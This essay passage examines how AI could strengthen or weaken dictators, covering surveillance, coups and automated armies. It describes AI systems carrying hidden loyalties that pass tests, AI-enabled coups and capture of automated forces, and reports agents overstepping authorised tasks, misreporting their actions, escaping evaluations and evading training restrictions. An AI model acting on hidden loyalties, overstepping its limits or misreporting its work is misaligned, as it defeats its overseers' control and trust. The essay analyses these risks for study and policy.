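The ruler's opponents can use AI too. In 2020 Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian technologist, published a video showing how AI might reveal the faces of masked riot police. This matters for the enforcer check because a policeman who expects people to recognise him later may be less willing to beat them. In 2024 Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated newsreaders to present their reports so that no human presenter risked arrest.

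Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model what happens when technology helps both a ruler and an opposition group. The ruler chooses how much effort to put into preventing the group from organising, and the group chooses how much effort to put into mobilising. If *S* is the chance that the ruler stops the group early, and *G* is the chance that a group he fails to stop brings him down, he falls with probability (1 − *S*) × *G*. Effort takes resources, and better technology reduces the amount each side needs for a given level of effort.

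In the model, better technology always leads the ruler to do more prevention, because prevention becomes easier for him and he expects his opponents to find mobilising easier too. The opposition's response is less certain, because organising becomes easier but is also more likely to be wasted. The table below gives an invented example in which *S* and *G* equal the two sides' efforts, and each side's cost is half its cost level times the square of its effort.

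| Cost level for both sides | Chance that the ruler stops the group early | Chance that a surviving group wins | Chance that the ruler falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

The first improvement in technology makes the ruler slightly more likely to fall, and later ones make him much safer. Dragu and Lupu also find that the effect need not always go in the same direction. If the cost level in the third row falls to 0.5 for the opposition alone, the ruler's chance of falling still drops from 25% to 22%, but he is worse off because he has to spend much more on prevention. The model therefore predicts that rulers will try to block a tool that helps only their opponents.

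Activists may have an advantage for a while after a new tool appears. In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu (2022) warn against drawing long-term conclusions from these early successes, because governments can be slower to learn to use the tool but have far more resources once they do. The uprisings of 2011, which Kendall-Taylor and Frantz linked to social media, may partly reflect this delay.

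Better prevention would keep even more uprisings out of the exit data. It could also make a fall in killings misleading, because soldiers may shoot fewer protesters when there are fewer protests, even if the ruler is just as brutal.

### Monitoring officials and officers

Most of this evidence concerns the public, although insiders carry out about two-thirds of forced removals. In Dragu and Lupu's model, the ruler faces an organised opposition rather than a defence minister who commands troops.

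Governments do monitor their own officials. Xu cites research by Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu, who found that accusations on the Chinese social network Weibo helped predict which officials would later face corruption charges. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 on an AI system called Zero Trust, which checked government databases for signs of corruption, such as suspicious property transfers. The system had helped catch 8,721 officials in about 30 counties and cities since 2012, but several local governments had stopped using it.

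Both examples concern corruption, which is easier to detect than disloyalty because it tends to leave financial records. A ruler can also use evidence of corruption against an official he distrusts for other reasons. But the fate of Zero Trust suggests that officials can resist surveillance that depends on their cooperation.

Plotters are also so rare that even an accurate system would flag many loyal officers. Suppose 10 of a country's 2,000 senior officers are plotting, and a system correctly flags 90% of plotters but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 9 plotters and about 100 loyal officers. If the ruler arrests all of them, he frightens the rest of the army and gives loyal officers a reason to rebel. If he only has them followed, he can focus on about 109 suspects instead of 2,000. He therefore gains more from AI if he can investigate quietly.

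Xu suggests another way surveillance may lower the risk of a coup. If it helps a ruler stop protests early, he less often needs soldiers to put them down, so the army has less power over him. This fits Svolik's account of how repression empowers soldiers, but Xu does not test it and leaves it for future research.

### Surveillance staff as insiders

A ruler who relies less on the army may rely more on the people who run his surveillance. Security chiefs have turned on rulers, as the KGB's chairman turned on Khrushchev. The head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at a private dinner in 1979.

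Records can also damage the ruler who ordered them. Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, secretly filmed himself bribing politicians and businessmen. In September 2000 a television channel broadcast one of the tapes, and President Alberto Fujimori's government collapsed within about two months. A modern surveillance archive may hold compromising material on thousands of officials, including the ruler's closest allies. Anyone who can copy, delete or alter it could use it for blackmail.

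AI changes how many people carry out surveillance and what jobs they do. Beraja and colleagues found that police hired fewer staff in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Xu argues that digital surveillance lets a ruler avoid building a large bureaucracy of human watchers who might threaten him. With fewer watchers, fewer people could refuse an order, but each may control more information.

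Few governments can rely on surveillance software alone. It may identify a suspect, but someone still has to go and question or arrest that person. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organisations.

The ruler can try to protect himself by having several agencies watch one another, much as some rulers set up rival forces to watch the army. But competing agencies hide information from one another. If he lets one agency combine all the data, its director can see what every other insider is doing and may be able to hide his own plans. An AI system that reported only to the ruler would reduce this danger, but he would still depend on whoever maintained it unless he could check their work himself.

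### A ruler misled by his own data

AI may also make a ruler overconfident. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that machine learning can reinforce an autocracy's mistakes because the system learns from data the regime has distorted. Frightened citizens hide their opinions, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. A model trained on this data can show a false consensus until unrest breaks out. Democratic governments have some chance of noticing their errors through elections, a free press and open argument.

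Suppose 60% of citizens want the ruler gone but half of them hide it, so his AI surveillance system identifies 30% of citizens as hostile. He then arrests some critics, and 80% of those who want him gone now hide it. The system identifies only 12% of citizens as hostile, so the arrests seem to have worked, although 60% still want him gone. He may then call an election he expects to win, as Pinochet and Ortega did without AI. Xu accepts that repression could worsen a ruler's information in this way, and adds that rulers can limit the problem by making repression less visible.

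Citizens can hide their opinions from surveillance more easily than their behaviour. A citizen can praise the ruler online while hating him, but would find it harder to attend a secret meeting without leaving some record of their phone, car or face. The results from Chinese prefectures suggest that surveillance can reduce unrest even when people conceal what they think. A ruler might therefore have a good idea of who organises protests and still badly underestimate how many people would join one.

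AI might reveal to a dictator that two generals met at a country house, but it will have more trouble predicting what a garrison commander will do on the night of a coup. Most of the officers Singh interviewed chose a side by guessing which one would win. Before the coup begins, a commander may have made no plan and told nobody anything, which leaves little for surveillance to detect.

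## How automated force would affect coups and their prevention

A ruler who cannot predict what a garrison commander will do during a coup could try to replace the garrison with machines. If drones and robots could guard the palace and clear the streets, and always obeyed him, he would have less reason to care what his soldiers thought of him. No ruler has yet kept or lost power because of such a force, so the exit data cannot show its effects, and researchers can only infer them from how soldiers behave now.

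### Taking power with few followers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many people to cooperate, and the paper describes three ways AI could remove that need.

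A head of government or a military commander could replace his staff with AI systems loyal to him alone, perhaps at first for ordinary reasons such as speed or cost. Their loyalty would matter only when he gave an order that officials and soldiers would have refused. Automating part of the army could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

The people who build AI systems could also give them hidden loyalties. Such a system would pass its tests and behave normally in service, then act for its builder when the chance came. A ruler who deployed it would unknowingly be arming its builder. If the system helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

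Finally, a few people in an AI company or a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, weapons design or cyber-attacks. They would not need to command troops at first.

These arguments depend on forecasts. AI systems would have to do what their controller wanted and match or surpass human experts at the work a coup requires, which for an automated army includes operating in a crowded city. Governments would also have to give these systems weapons and official powers before anyone had good rules for controlling them.

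Of these dangers, exclusive access is the closest to present conditions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company said that with the right tools the model could find unknown weaknesses in secure systems and develop ways to attack them without human help. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This limit is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it leaves the testers better equipped than anyone who might want to check them. Nothing suggests that any of them has sought political power.

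### States that need fewer people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no plot. They argue that even where nobody votes, governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs workers who pay taxes, officials who carry out its decisions and soldiers who protect it.

In their account, security forces restrain a government in two ways. If it does too much harm to the groups from which it recruits soldiers and police, those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individuals or whole units can also refuse orders. Automation would weaken both restraints. States would still have strong reasons to automate, because their rivals may be doing it and because machines under firm control do not take bribes or build a political following.

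Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison supports only part of the argument, because rentier states still need soldiers. Muammar Gaddafi had plenty of oil money, but part of his army joined the revolt of 2011.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that a few capital owners, executives and officials could end up holding power once citizens' labour loses its value. He worries more about AI-enabled coups because they would concentrate power further. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose control too, unless the AI systems pursued their own goals. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, disagrees, arguing in an interview with Robert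 Wiblin that humans could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' goals, and that states would stop needing their citizens.

This dispute bears on whether anyone around a dictator would still have power over him. If Davidson is right, the dictator would still have to fear the few insiders who controlled the systems. On Duvenaud's view, the dictator himself might eventually lose control.

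Neither account shows that a ruler with an automated army could keep power permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. For example, automation would not stop a ruler from ageing, so control of the army would still have to pass to a successor.

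### The effect on each way out of office

There is good evidence that plotters usually need soldiers and that a ruler is more likely to fall when his army abandons him. The table assumes that machines will be able to replace those soldiers and will obey, but this is conjecture.

| Way out of office | If the ruler controls the machines | If someone else gains control of them |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | Harder, because plotters have fewer soldiers to win over | Easier, because the plotter needs fewer followers |
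| Popular uprising | Harder, because the machines will not refuse to repress | The new controller decides whether to defend the ruler |
| Electoral defeat | The ruler can defy the result more easily | The new controller can enforce the result or ignore it |
| Foreign intervention | Depends on the strength of the attacker | A foreign state could turn the ruler's own weapons on him |
| Natural death | No direct effect | No direct effect, but control could decide the succession |

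If the rate in Svolik's leader data applies, the military took part in about 169 of his 205 insider removals. Another 32 rulers fell to popular uprisings, where the soldiers' behaviour usually mattered a great deal. An automated force controlled only by the ruler could therefore have made up to two-thirds of the 303 forced exits harder to achieve.

Few rulers could automate their forces all at once, and the transition would be dangerous for them. De Bruin found that coup attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a rival force. Officers would have even more reason to resent a force that could take their jobs. Sudduth's model of purges also suggests this danger, since officers whose chances of a successful coup will fall once the machines arrive have a reason to act before then. A ruler could reduce the danger by automating slowly and presenting the change as modernisation.

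A finished system could protect the ruler from a rebellious colonel, but it would also give plotters a new target, its command centre. In the earlier example of ten army units, imagine that four are automated and take orders from one centre. Each of the other six commanders will join a coup once at least four units have rebelled. If the centre's director stays loyal, a colonel who rebels has only his own unit, and nobody joins him. If the director rebels, all four automated units move at once and the other six join.

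A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. The ally who had to sound out eight officers under close surveillance had a 39% chance of success, so he stayed loyal. If he needs only one engineer, and that conversation carries the same 10% risk of exposure, he has a 90% chance of going undetected and then a 90% chance of success. His overall chance is 81%, above the 73% at which he rebels. Automation could thus undo the protection the ruler gained from surveillance. The ruler would probably watch that engineer more closely than he had watched any officer, which would lower the ally's chance of success.

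The plotter might be an outsider. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that automated militaries could make coups more likely, because someone could capture them through political subversion, hidden instructions or a cyber-attack. They point out that a cyber-attack on such a force, unlike other kinds of warfare, can let the attacker take control of the enemy's military power as well as disable it.

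Someone who seized power this way would still have to govern. Officials and miners could strike, as Serbian miners did in 2000, and a group of five would have nobody to replace them. That protection would last only as long as the state needed people to do those jobs. Such a coup could also produce a ruler with even fewer people to satisfy than the one he removed, because plotters who need almost no followers have few promises to make.

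### Who can give the orders

Whether automation makes a dictator safer therefore depends heavily on who can command the machines.

| Arrangement | Ruler orders force against the public | Others try to remove the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds command | Nobody in the chain of command can refuse | They have to capture the command system |
| Several people must agree | They can block the order if enough of them refuse | They can use the machines only if they can act without him |
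| The system refuses unlawful orders | It obeys if the order is legal | It refuses unless the removal is legal |

A dictator would prefer to command automated forces alone. He would not have to consult a general before clearing protesters from a square, but he could lose everything if one person betrayed him or stole the means of control. Because he would sleep, travel and sometimes fall ill, he would probably have to trust a deputy or a technical staff.

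Joint control makes both misuse and capture harder. Suppose any three of five officials can authorise force. If each has a 10% chance of approving an unlawful order and they decide independently, the order gets through less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% if one official decides alone. The arrangement would also rarely block a lawful order. If each official fails to approve one 10% of the time, at least three will still approve it more than 99% of the time.

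These odds depend on the five deciding independently, which a dictator would try to prevent. He could appoint all five and punish anyone who refused. Joint control would restrain him only if the officials had some power he could not take away, as allies do in what Svolik calls a contested autocracy. Officials who can only withhold approval might stop a massacre but leave the ruler in office. The officials can also remove him if three of them can give orders without him.

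A system that refuses unlawful orders would work best in a democracy. The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose include rules to stop AI systems from helping anyone seize power. A system that follows such rules could replace some of the protection that soldiers now provide by refusing illegal orders, without depending on soldiers to risk their careers.

In a dictatorship, the same system might protect the ruler. Coups are illegal by Powell and Thyne's definition, so a law-abiding force would not take part in them, however brutal the ruler. Yet it could carry out any repression he had made legal. Sheikh Hasina's generals decided not to fire on people to enforce a curfew, although weeks earlier her government had authorised soldiers to shoot curfew-breakers. An automated force that checked only whether the order was legal might have fired.

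The system would also need some way to decide who the lawful ruler was. In 1987 Ben Ali, then Tunisia's prime minister, declared President Bourguiba unfit and removed him, citing a medical report and an article of the constitution. An automated force would have helped Ben Ali if it treated those documents as valid, and defended Bourguiba if it did not. Anyone who could change what the system counted as law would have much of the power of a commander.

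Davidson and colleagues also want AI developers to check their systems for hidden loyalties and to share their most capable models with several parties. They want governments to oversee leading AI projects more closely and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers is a form of counterbalancing. A hidden loyalty in one company's machines would not compromise the other suppliers' machines, but armed rivals make a coup more likely to turn into a civil war. Sharing the most capable models, meanwhile, gives more people the chance to misuse them, a concern reflected in OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber capabilities.

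Getting governments to accept such limits is harder. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes the existing checks on military, intelligence and police powers as weak. Contracts often require AI companies to keep no data on how governments use their systems, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to investigate. As AI replaces officials, fewer people will be left to refuse or delay an illegal order.

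These are obstacles in countries where legislatures and courts still work. A dictator could ignore the proposals altogether unless foreign suppliers refused to sell him systems without safeguards. Chinese firms' growing exports of facial recognition suggest that he could find a supplier that required fewer safeguards.

### Machines and their keepers in 2026

Armies in 2026 still need soldiers. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the think tank Center for a New American Security, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that people still control most drones remotely. He expects competition for speed to eventually push humans out of these decisions, but thinks this will take decades.

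Some weapons already act alone within narrow limits. Defensive guns on warships can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator, and some attack drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link. Neither task requires telling a protester from a passer-by or holding a ministry building for a week. The best-known police killing by robot, in Dallas in 2016, involved no autonomy, as officers steered a robot carrying explosives towards a gunman.

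Drones still need many people to operate them. In the early 2010s, the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took about 170 people, including mechanics, remote pilots and intelligence analysts. Better software would replace some of the pilots and analysts, but somebody would still have to fuel, arm and repair the aircraft. A ruler who replaced his infantry with drones would depend on the crews who did this work.

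However, maintenance crews would be a weaker check than soldiers. A ruler loses soldiers' help as soon as they refuse to fire, but if mechanics walk out, the machines keep working until they need fuel or repairs, which may be long enough to break up a protest. A walkout would hurt the ruler more in a crisis that lasted for weeks.

It is also unclear whether AI systems would obey reliably. The best recent evidence comes from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

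The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. A dictator would face the same difficulty, because he would want machines that kept going when a crowd resisted but would also need them to stop on his order and report truthfully what they had done.

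According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised cyber-attacks in simulations. Digital Trends reports that other OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Human supervision also takes time. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The delay did little apparent harm in that case, but coup plotters can take a capital in less time.

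All these cases involve software agents in tests or training, not weapons, and a government could build a much simpler military system that was easier to control. But the cases are good evidence that developers cannot yet make their most capable agents keep to their orders, which both an automated coup and an automated defence against one would require.

An AI agent that disobeys is also a poorer check on a ruler than a soldier who refuses to shoot. The soldier may refuse out of conscience, because he fears prosecution or because he expects the ruler to fall. An agent that oversteps its orders to finish a task might use more force than the ruler wanted.

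Machines may also fail together. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of refusing an order and decide separately, about ten will refuse. If 1,000 machines share software with a 1% chance of misreading the order, usually none will fail, but about one time in a hundred all of them will.

A ruler who used AI agents to take or keep power might lose it to them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to seize power, because the plotter would have to trust them and could not easily use people to control them. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the discussion suggests that the danger would be much lower after the coup, partly because the coup would end the race to build AI within that country. Both views are conjecture, but a cautious ruler might take the danger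 seriously enough to keep human soldiers who could shut the AI systems down. He would then depend on those soldiers to obey him.
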